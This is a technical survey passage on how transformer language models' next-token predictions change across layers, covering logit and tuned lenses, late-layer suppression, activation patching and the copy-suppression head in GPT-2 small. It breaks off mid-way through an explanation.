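# Non-monotonic predictions and late-layer suppression in transformer language models

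## How predictions are read layer by layer, and what steady refinement claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model processes text through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part, whose heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, whose neurons work on each position separately. Training scores only the prediction made after the last layer.

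Since 2020, researchers have also decoded intermediate layers by treating each one as if it were the last. This gives a *prediction trajectory*, which is the sequence of next-token distributions for a single input, one per layer. Researchers usually describe the trajectory as the steady refinement of one prediction, but some trajectories fit this description badly. A token can rank first for many layers and then lose that rank near the output, and some attention heads and neurons lower the scores of tokens that the rest of the network raises. A trajectory is *non-monotonic* when a stated quantity, such as a token's probability, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Whether such cases count against steady refinement depends on what the decoding method computes and which quantity should be improving.

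### From the residual stream to a probability

At each token position the network carries a running vector, the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the input token, and every layer adds its output to it. With $h_\ell$ for the stream on entry to layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for what the layer computes,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of small transformers on this sum, and pointed out that it extends one level further down: the heads within an attention layer also add their outputs independently. No layer can overwrite the stream. To remove something, a layer has to add its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that do just that. They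 guessed that these components free up room for later layers, and noted that the deletion might happen only on some inputs.

To turn the final vector into a prediction, the network rescales it (the *final normalization*) and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which has one column per token. The results are the *logits*, a raw score $\pi_v$ for each token $v$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

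$$\pi = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{\pi_v}}{\sum_w e^{\pi_w}}.$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, $\sigma(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean first and adds a learned bias at the end. Because of the division, a component that makes the stream vector longer shrinks the share of everything already in it.

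### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens* comes from a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate vector:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The model's real output is $\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\big)W_U$, so the lens shows what the model would predict if every remaining update were zero.

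A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The post offers two reasons why trained transformers mostly do not do this. Residual connections make it easy to leave a vector as it is, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over one large one. These are only tendencies, and the lens works better on some models than on others.

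Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, made two repairs. Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates, since later layers may add something far from zero on average; a learned constant $b_\ell$ takes its place. And the coding of information in the stream drifts with depth, so a learned matrix $A_\ell$ translates from layer $\ell$'s coding into the one that the unembedding expects:

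$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ and keeps the model frozen. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v \log (p_v/q_v)$ between the final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Belrose and colleagues used the model's own output as the target, rather than the actual next tokens, so that training would not push the lens to learn things the model had not learned.

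The tuned lens forecasts the final output, so it can hide late suppression. If the last few layers lower a token's logit by about the same amount in every context, the constant $b_\ell$ can absorb much of that change, and the tuned trajectory will show little or no late drop. The logit lens does no forecasting, so it would show the drop, but it can also show a token leading early only because earlier layers encode information differently from the final layer. A late reversal that appears under both lenses is therefore better evidence of suppression than one that appears only under the logit lens. Both lenses are also based on the assumption that each layer normalizes its input, as in nearly all recent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, say it is unclear whether the refinement view suits the original transformer, which normalized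 after each addition.

### Where the refinement picture came from

The idea of steady refinement predates its application to language models. Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers with the same additive design as transformers. Around 2016, researchers found that they could delete almost any layer from a trained ResNet, or shuffle some of its layers, and lose little accuracy. This is hard to explain if every layer builds a new level of abstraction on the one below. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that groups of successive layers work on the same features, with the first layer making a rough estimate and the rest refining it. Formally, each layer's value $a^k_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the feature's eventual value $A_i$, so $\mathbb{E}[a^k_i - A_i]=0$. They tested this on 5,000 images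 in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four stages, but the last stage underestimated the eventual values. Within each stage, the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer.

What converges in that account is a feature. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, moved the idea to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from feeding vector $h$ to the final classifier. If each layer changes the vector only slightly, a first-order expansion gives

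$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

Training lowers the left side, and one way to do this is to make each product on the right negative, which means that each layer's update points downhill on the loss surface. Jastrzębski and colleagues called this *iterative inference*. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they found that the cosine between update and gradient was negative in every block and most negative in the higher blocks. The lower blocks made large changes and did not fit the small-step assumption well.

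The argument shows that layers tend to lower the loss, but an individual layer may raise it if later layers more than make up for the increase, because only the sum of their contributions has to be low. Where steps are large, the higher-order terms that the argument neglects can dominate.

The idea of steady refinement in language models took hold through *interpreting GPT*, which decoded the layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The predictions sometimes began as nonsense, then became shallow guesses of the right part of speech, then better guesses. By the middle of the network there was usually a "pretty good guess", which later layers refined. The post is more cautious about this pattern than its reputation suggests. After "model with 175" in a sentence about GPT-3, the leading guess was "million" early on and a comma at the end, while the correct word was "billion". In a text that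 repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the earlier phrase was available to copy from the start. An addendum withdraws the description of a distribution moving smoothly towards the final prediction, because KL divergence is not a distance and does not measure progress along a path.

Belrose and colleagues adopted iterative inference as their framework and gave it its best-known statement for transformers. They wrote that trajectories have a strong tendency to "converge smoothly to the final output distribution", with lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) at each successive layer. They also repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, over about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least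 95% of the time. The cosine was small, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude, but it was far beyond chance in a space of more than eight million dimensions, where random vectors gave a 5th percentile of about −0.0006.

The dimension count is the width of the stream times the length of the sequence, so each measurement pools all the positions in a long passage. A layer's combined update across a passage nearly always points slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, but the updates at many single positions could still point towards higher loss. With a cosine of 0.05, nearly all of each update is at right angles to the gradient. In a second test, Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, as others had done with ResNets. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

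Later restatements sometimes make a stronger claim. Paulo and colleagues summarize the tuned-lens result as accuracy that "increases monotonically with depth". Their own experiments measured perplexity, which fell monotonically under the tuned lens in Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent alternatives to the transformer. But a steady fall in perplexity does not guarantee a steady rise in accuracy, which depends only on which token ranks first.

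### Three versions of the claim

"Each layer improves the prediction" can mean at least three things. In the *loss version*, the readout's average loss falls with depth, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. In the *agreement version*, the readout gets closer to the model's own final output, whether or not that output is right. KL divergence measures this, as does the rank that an intermediate layer gives to the model's final top token. In the *confidence version*, the readout's distribution becomes more concentrated, so its entropy falls. The perplexity curves of Belrose and colleagues measure the first, and the rank and KL plots in *interpreting GPT* measure the second. The remark in the same post that uncertainty has mostly gone by the middle layers is an example of the third.

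Refinement in the first sense, a lower average loss, does not imply refinement in the third, greater confidence. Take a class of contexts with two possible continuations, in which the leading one is correct 70% of the time. If an intermediate readout gives the leading continuation a probability of 95%, the average loss is $-0.7\ln 0.95 - 0.3\ln 0.05 \approx 0.93$. If a later layer lowers that probability to 70%, the loss drops to about 0.61. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy triples from 0.20 to 0.61, so the prediction has improved while becoming less confident.

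Falling entropy does not guarantee falling loss either. Jastrzębski and colleagues reported an example in 2017. Over the last five blocks of their classifier, entropy fell in every group of images they examined, but the loss on test images rose after the final block.

Falling loss also does not guarantee growing agreement with the final output. Suppose two continuations, A and B, are equally likely to occur, and three successive readouts give A probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.7, the last being the final output. Average loss falls at each step, from 0.92 to 0.84 to 0.78, but the divergence from the final output rises from 0.03 to 0.45 before falling to zero, and the top token changes from A to B and back. *Reversals*, changes of the top-ranked token between an earlier layer and the output, can therefore occur even when loss falls at every step.

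The loss and agreement versions are usually claims about averages, which can hide exceptions. If a layer lowers the loss by 0.2 on nine tokens out of ten and raises it by 1 on the tenth, the average loss still falls by 0.08. A smooth perplexity curve is therefore good evidence for the loss version over a body of text, but weak evidence about any single trajectory.

A more demanding reading treats the trajectory as a rational observer's belief, updated as evidence comes in. Belrose and colleagues use this standard to criticise the logit lens. A rational belief should not move in a predictable direction, but the lens's outputs do, because in some models they lean towards particular tokens until the very end. Evidence should also lower a well-calibrated observer's uncertainty on average, though one surprising item may raise it. If average entropy rises late in a network, confidence does not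 grow as this reading requires, and one can look for the reason. Either one of the readouts is badly calibrated (its probabilities do not match how often it is right) or information has become harder to decode along the way.

### Suppression needs a reference

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have logits 4, 3 and 0 near the end of the network, and a late layer subtracts 2 from A. A different layer might instead add 2 to B and C.

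| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Probabilities before | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Logits after subtracting 2 from A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Logits after adding 2 to B and C | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Probabilities after either change | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Logits minus their mean, before | 1.67 | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Logits minus their mean, after either change | 0.33 | 1.33 | −1.67 |

If A, B and C are the only tokens, lowering A's logit produces the same distribution as raising the logits of B and C by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The output distribution therefore doesn't show whether A was suppressed or B and C were promoted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that logits have an arbitrary baseline. They add that a token's log-probability may rise because its own logit rose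 or because its competitors' logits fell, and that these probably involve different mechanisms.

Suppression therefore has to be defined relative to something. McGrath and colleagues subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. By that measure, A loses 1.33 in both scenarios, while B and C each gain 0.67. Subtracting 2 from one token's logit moves the mean by 0.67 when there are three tokens, but by only 0.00004 when there are 50,257, so in the larger vocabulary the centred logit falls by almost the full 2. The other common reference is a rival token. In the example, the difference between A and B goes from +1 to −1. The two references can disagree even in a full-sized vocabulary. For example, a component that adds 1 to A and 3 to B promotes A relative to the mean but suppresses it relative to B.

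The example also shows when suppression lowers the loss. The change reduces the loss by about 0.98 if B or C is the actual continuation and increases it by about 1.02 if A is. On average, the layer helps if A is correct in fewer than about 49% of such contexts, whereas the earlier readout gave A a probability of 72%. A layer that overturns the leading token can therefore lower average loss while replacing a correct prediction in a large minority of cases.

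### Direct effect, ablation and patching

Lenses decode the residual stream as a whole. To find out which component changed the prediction for a token, researchers use three other techniques, which can give different results for the same component.

The *direct effect* is what a component's own output adds to a token's logit. Since the stream is a sum, one can pass a single summand $c$ through the last step:

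$$\mathrm{DE}_v(c) = \Big[\tfrac{c}{\sigma(h_L)}\,G\,W_U\Big]_v - \text{mean over all tokens},$$

where $G$ holds the learned gains. McGrath and colleagues hold $\sigma$ at the value it took in the actual run. The calculation is then linear, and the direct effects of all components, together with the embedding's, add up to the final centred logit. A negative value means suppression relative to the mean. This is exact bookkeeping, and it costs nothing beyond an ordinary run. But it leaves out whatever a component does by way of later ones, so an early head on which everything else depends can have a direct effect near zero. Holding $\sigma$ fixed also conceals a second route: a component that adds a large vector in directions the unembedding ignores has no direct effect, and yet it shrinks the differences between all logits and lowers confidence.

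*Ablation* replaces the component's output and lets the rest of the network respond, so it measures the total effect, both direct and indirect. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset (*mean ablation*), or its output on an unrelated input (*resample ablation*). Zero is simple, but it may be a value that never occurs in normal operation. Belrose and colleagues give the example of a direction along which activations are always large and nearly constant. Zeroing it does great damage, though it carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the variation, but the average may not resemble any actual output. Resample ablation uses a value the component really produces, but it also brings in content from the other input. This makes the results noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

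An ablation shows what changes when a component is missing, which may differ from what the component contributes when present. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, but the total effect of ablating it is only 0.2. Later components make up the difference of about 0.3, which is called *self-repair*.

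*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. According to *PatchLens* (2026), it intervenes on the network's state, whereas the logit lens reads it. The standard procedure takes three runs. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", records the normal output, "Rome". The third repeats the second but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart from the first. If the output moves towards "Paris", the stored activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

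The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish *denoising*, which copies an activation from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from *noising*, which copies from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the activation is necessary. Resample ablation is a form of noising. In their toy example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but noising it breaks the behaviour. When either of two components is enough, as with heads that can replace one another, noising one may change nothing, while denoising either has an effect. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output as a sign that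 the relevant information lies elsewhere, but in both of these cases that inference could be wrong.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads can locate the components that distinguish the two, but it will miss those that only determine that the answer is a country. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping the subject with adding random noise to its embedding. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal operating range, and they recommend swapping.

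The choice of measure may matter most when studying suppression. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, two of the known heads work against the correct name. Using swapped prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of these heads when they measured the probability of the correct name, but both when they measured the logit difference between the names. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but they warn that damage that simply flattens the distribution lowers the wrong answer's score and so looks like an improvement. They therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They also describe a problem they regard as unsolved, which is that a researcher who finds half of the components that help with a task, and none of those that hurt, may seem to have explained all of the performance or more. KL divergence from the full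 model's output penalizes deviations in either direction, but it also picks up many differences unrelated to the task.

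## How often the leading token changes on ordinary text

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) counted how often the top-ranked token changes across layers, which a fall in average loss does not show. The four open models were GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random points, gave each model the part before the cut, and decoded every layer with a tuned lens.

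Their measure, the *decision flip rate*, is the percentage of top-ranked tokens at layer $\ell$ that differ from the model's final top token. They computed it separately for four groups of tokens: the ten commonest, which make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90, the next 900, and all the rest. With $q_\ell$ for the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, $p$ for the final distribution and $B$ for a group of tokens,

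$$\mathrm{flip}_\ell(B) = \Pr\big(\arg\max q_\ell \neq \arg\max p \,\big|\, \arg\max q_\ell \in B\big).$$

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranks first for more than 75% of prefixes. Only about 33% of final predictions are among those ten tokens, so the top-ranked token must change for at least 42% of prefixes. The measured rate is much higher. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when one of these ten tokens ranks first at the first layer, it no longer ranks first at the final layer in almost 80% of cases. For tokens outside the thousand most common, the figure is close to 100%.

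Gupta and colleagues conclude that later layers replace about 60–80% of early top-ranked guesses, but they give the figure as more than 80% in their introduction. The higher figure fits Pythia's first layer better. Common tokens ranked first at that layer are later replaced 80% of the time, which already accounts for 60% of all prefixes, and nearly all the rare tokens ranked first are replaced too. The 60–80% range presumably includes other models or slightly later layers.

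They call the pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so their best available guess is a token that is common everywhere. On this account, a high early flip rate is compatible with steady refinement. If a readout always ranked "the" first, and the final predictions matched the word's 4–5% frequency in the text, about 95% of these guesses would change. Every change could lower the loss, and no layer would have suppressed a prediction that the network had built up from context.

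Whether the network itself makes these early guesses is less clear. If a layer carries little usable information, a lens trained to match the final output does best by returning the model's average output, in which common tokens rank first. Under the logit lens, most early leaders come from outside the thousand commonest tokens. Gupta and colleagues blame the logit lens for this, since it decodes early layers badly, and give three reasons to trust the tuned lens:

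- Its average probabilities for common tokens match those of the final layer.
- Common tokens dominate only in early layers, although the same loss function trains the lens for every layer.
- When they cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, it remained the second most frequent early leader in Pythia-6.9B.

A lens that falls back on averages when it lacks information would also pass the first two tests. The result of the third test is harder to explain this way, but it concerns a single token.

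### What still changes in the late layers

The flip rate falls with depth and must reach zero at the output, where the readout is the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues plot this decline without stating percentages for late layers, but their other experiments indicate which predictions settle late. They recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction reached rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, this was on average around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

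When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token emerged even later, around layer 27 on average, while the second emerged around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The model has 32 layers, so in many of these prompts another token led well into the last quarter of the network. Since the experiment kept only correct answers, these late changes replaced a wrong token with the right one.

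The leading token also changes late on questions with a fixed set of answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D, Pythia-6.9B moved the four letters to the top of the ranking within the first half of its layers and kept reordering them after that. On a sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues checked this division into two stages with activation patching, which does not require a lens. They copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment prompt into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later layer. The tuned lens located this switch correctly in three models but failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" ranked near the top even though it was not an allowed answer. The patching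 results support the claim that the model first narrows its prediction to a set of options, but they do not test whether it then reorders the options within that set.

Wrong answers tend to settle at later layers, but the layer at which an answer settles is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models and correlated wrong answers with the depth at which the prediction settled. It found that 97% of the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

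### How a smooth average hides reversals

The *top-1 overlap* is the share of inputs on which a layer's leading token is already the final one, which equals one minus the flip rate. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap and the KL divergence from the final output in 26 protein language models from seven families. These models predict amino acids instead of words. For text models, they rely on earlier studies. Across 40 protein sequences, divergence generally fell with depth and overlap rose. In many models the overlap was fairly high from early on, while most of the fall in divergence came later. They infer that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust confidence.

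This is good evidence for smooth averages, but it only partly applies to text. A protein model chooses among about 20 amino acids, so its early and final top choices can match far more easily than those of a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used protein model, overlap rose most in the final layers, so many leading tokens changed late. When Siji and colleagues used each layer's readout to predict the effects of mutations, average performance in some models also dipped at intermediate layers before recovering.

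A small example shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose three prompts give the right token these probabilities at four successive layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean probability | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Mean loss | 1.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

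The mean probability of the correct answer rises and the mean loss falls at every layer, but on the third prompt the probability peaks at layer 2 and then declines. If each prompt has only two possible answers, the model gets the third prompt right at layer 2 and wrong at the output. The number of right answers still rises from one at layer 2 to two at layer 4.

The flip rate would reflect part of this. The leading answer differs from the final one on two of the three prompts at layer 1 and on all three at layer 2, so the rate rises from 67% to 100% while the loss falls. But the third prompt counts as unchanged at layer 1, because the same wrong answer leads there and at the output. The flip rate compares each layer only with the output, so it misses changes in between. A fall in the flip rate also shows only the net change. If 10% of inputs come to agree with the final token between two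 layers and 6% stop agreeing, the rate drops by 4 points, and the curve doesn't show the 6%.

Detecting such cases requires following each input separately. One way is to compare the layer at which the correct token first takes the lead with the layer from which it stays in the lead. If the two differ, the token has led, lost the lead and regained it. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens to measure this gap on questions whose answer lay in one of several documents in the prompt. The correct token first took the lead at a similar depth wherever the relevant document was, but the gap was many layers larger on average when the document was in the middle of the prompt than when it came first or last. Because Kongmanee used only the logit lens, some of the lost leads may be decoding errors.

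### Three geometric phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report a quantity that rises, plateaus and then falls across the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It describes which directions in the residual stream a trained lens has to correct, so it is not a probability or an accuracy.

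Their lens is a tuned lens with $I + A_\ell$ as its matrix, so here $A_\ell$ holds only the correction that layer $\ell$ needs. They decompose $A_\ell$ into directions ordered by how strongly it acts on them, and keep the top $k$. These directions span a subspace, which they compare with the next layer's subspace. The similarity score is the mean cosine of the $k$ principal angles between the two,

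$$\mathrm{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r ,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. The score rises over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stays nearly level for three fifths, and falls over the last fifth.

The lens's accuracy rises throughout. Lombardo and colleagues measure it by Hit@1, the share of positions at which the lens ranks the final token first, and find that it increases monotonically with depth in all eight models. The logit lens gives much lower figures:

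| Phase | Average share of depth | Hit@1, trained lens | Hit@1, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 20% | 0.28–0.33 at layer 1 | about 0.01 |
| Plateau | 59% | rises to about 0.56 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Descent | 21% | still rising | 0.30–0.50 |

If "final token" means the model's own final prediction, the flip rate over all tokens is one minus Hit@1. The trained lens then gives a flip rate of about 70% at the first layer, which is within the range Gupta and colleagues report, and about 44% late in the plateau. That 44% of leading tokens would still have to change in roughly the last fifth of the network.

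Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as producing a set of candidates, raising one above the others, and rewriting it in a form that the unembedding can use. This interpretation fits the last phase, where updates to the stream grow up to ten times as large and the gap between the two lenses narrows. But the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and the similarity score may fall for a more mundane reason. The stream needs less and less correction near the output, so $A_\ell$ should shrink towards zero, and the leading directions of a tiny matrix can be largely noise. Because the score ignores the size of $A_\ell$, this noise alone could lower it.

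### How the lens shapes the answer

In some models, the internal representations change so much with depth that the logit lens gives misleading readings at most layers. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over a body of text and found that, at most layers, this average diverged from the average of the model's own predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers.

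The same error can occur near the output and look like a late reversal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored layers by how well a lens could decode the relevant answer from them. On geography questions in a Qwen model, layer 27 scored 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with a tuned lens, which removed an apparent collapse at the end of the network. In a Gemma model, the tuned lens raised the score of layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but did not remove the anomaly in the final layer.

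A trained lens can err in the opposite direction, by showing the final answer at early layers before the network has computed it. Suppose a layer's vector encodes only that a sentence concerns the capital of France. If such vectors nearly always lead to "Paris" at the output, the lens can learn to rank "Paris" first, although the network has not yet retrieved the name. An affine map can learn this kind of regularity even though it cannot reproduce everything the remaining layers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tuned lens may therefore obscure intermediate steps, and cites evidence that it skips over them more than the logit lens does.

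In steering experiments, the untrained logit lens was better than the tuned lens at identifying which layer to steer. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards a chosen answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for the best one in each of five families of tasks. The layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best or nearly the best in four families, whereas the tuned lens did as well only on geography. On analogies, steering at the layer chosen by the tuned lens gave 8% of the best available effect. This is probably because steering works through the model's own unembedding, which the logit lens applies without correction.

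The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found no significant effect on its results, though this was an exploratory check with 100 prompts and one training seed. When the lenses disagree, both may be right, because only the tuned lens is meant to predict the model's output.

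### Whether added depth does new work

If late layers only refine a finished prediction, adding more of them should help little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) argued for something close to this. According to Siji and colleagues' summary, each layer's contribution drops sharply around the middle of the network, and skipping a layer in the second half affects later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. The study also found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results when a question takes several steps.

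The geometric study is broadly consistent with this. In deeper models the plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last phases grow little. Lombardo and colleagues infer that the extra layers mostly choose among candidates the model already has.

Both results are compatible with late layers changing the top token. The skipping experiments measure how much later computation relies on a layer, and a layer near the end has little computation after it. If such a layer only lowers the leading token's logit at the current position, it will appear nearly useless on this measure even when it changes the prediction. A small reduction is enough to change the prediction when two candidates are almost tied.

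Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested whether models use their late layers mainly on hard problems, a pattern that an average over many tokens would hide. They generated short family stories ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word has to be one of 14 relations. To find the right one, a model has to combine two to ten relationships stated in the story. Each answer is a single token, so all the relevant computation happens in one forward pass. They chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer's state was to a readable answer, not what later layers would compute from that state.

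The evidence from pretrained models was mixed. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and their accuracy was poor throughout. Patching showed that in longer stories, information about a relationship generally spread sooner from its own position to later ones. In longer stories about siblings, it also reached the final position sooner, but this did not recur with more varied relationships.

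The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories. The right answer emerged later for harder stories, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the training changed only the attention weights, through small added matrices, the models kept their language ability and coped with longer stories, but the answer appeared at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth adaptively, though the evidence that they learn this from ordinary pretraining is limited.

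On the stories, the logit lens also gave the 14 relation words a very high combined probability about two thirds of the way through every pretrained model. In almost all the models, this probability then dipped in the final layers and entropy rose, which does not look like refinement. The change was most extreme in Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. On ten-step stories, its readout was right up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but 10% of the time at the output, where a blank line of underscores often ranked first. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt was part of the cause, because it lacked the chat format used in the model's later training.

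## An attention head that pushes down words already in the text

One of the last attention heads in GPT-2 small lowers the logits of words that the network would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. Researchers first found it in a task where it made the model perform worse.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task *indirect object identification*. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

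The model finds the answer by elimination. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer later heads' attention away from it. Three *name mover* heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To identify the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Replacing a name mover reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John", as one would expect. But replacing either of two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, increased it. (The numbering starts from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers.)

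These two heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues checked this by simulating a head that attends to a single name and ranking the tokens it would promote. For each name mover, the attended name ranked in the top five in more than 95% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the other two heads' output, the attended name ranked in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named the two heads *negative name mover heads* and speculated that these heads help the model "hedge" to avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

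### Copy suppression on one prompt

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on ordinary text and found a more general behaviour, which they call *copy suppression*. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit.

Their opening example is "All's fair in love and". The right continuation is "war", but the earlier layers predict "love", which has just occurred. What the head does about this depends on two matrices. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes. With $x_D$ for the residual stream at the current position, here "and", and $x_S$ for the stream at an earlier position, and leaving out biases, normalization and a constant scale,

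$$\mathrm{score}(D,S) = x_D W_{QK}\, x_S^\top, \qquad \mathrm{output}(D)=\sum_S a_{D,S}\; x_S W_{OV},$$

where the weights $a_{D,S}$ come from applying softmax to the scores.

1. **Prior copying.** By the time the stream reaches L10H7, the vector at "and" has a large component along the unembedding direction of "love". The logit lens therefore ranks "love" highly at this point.
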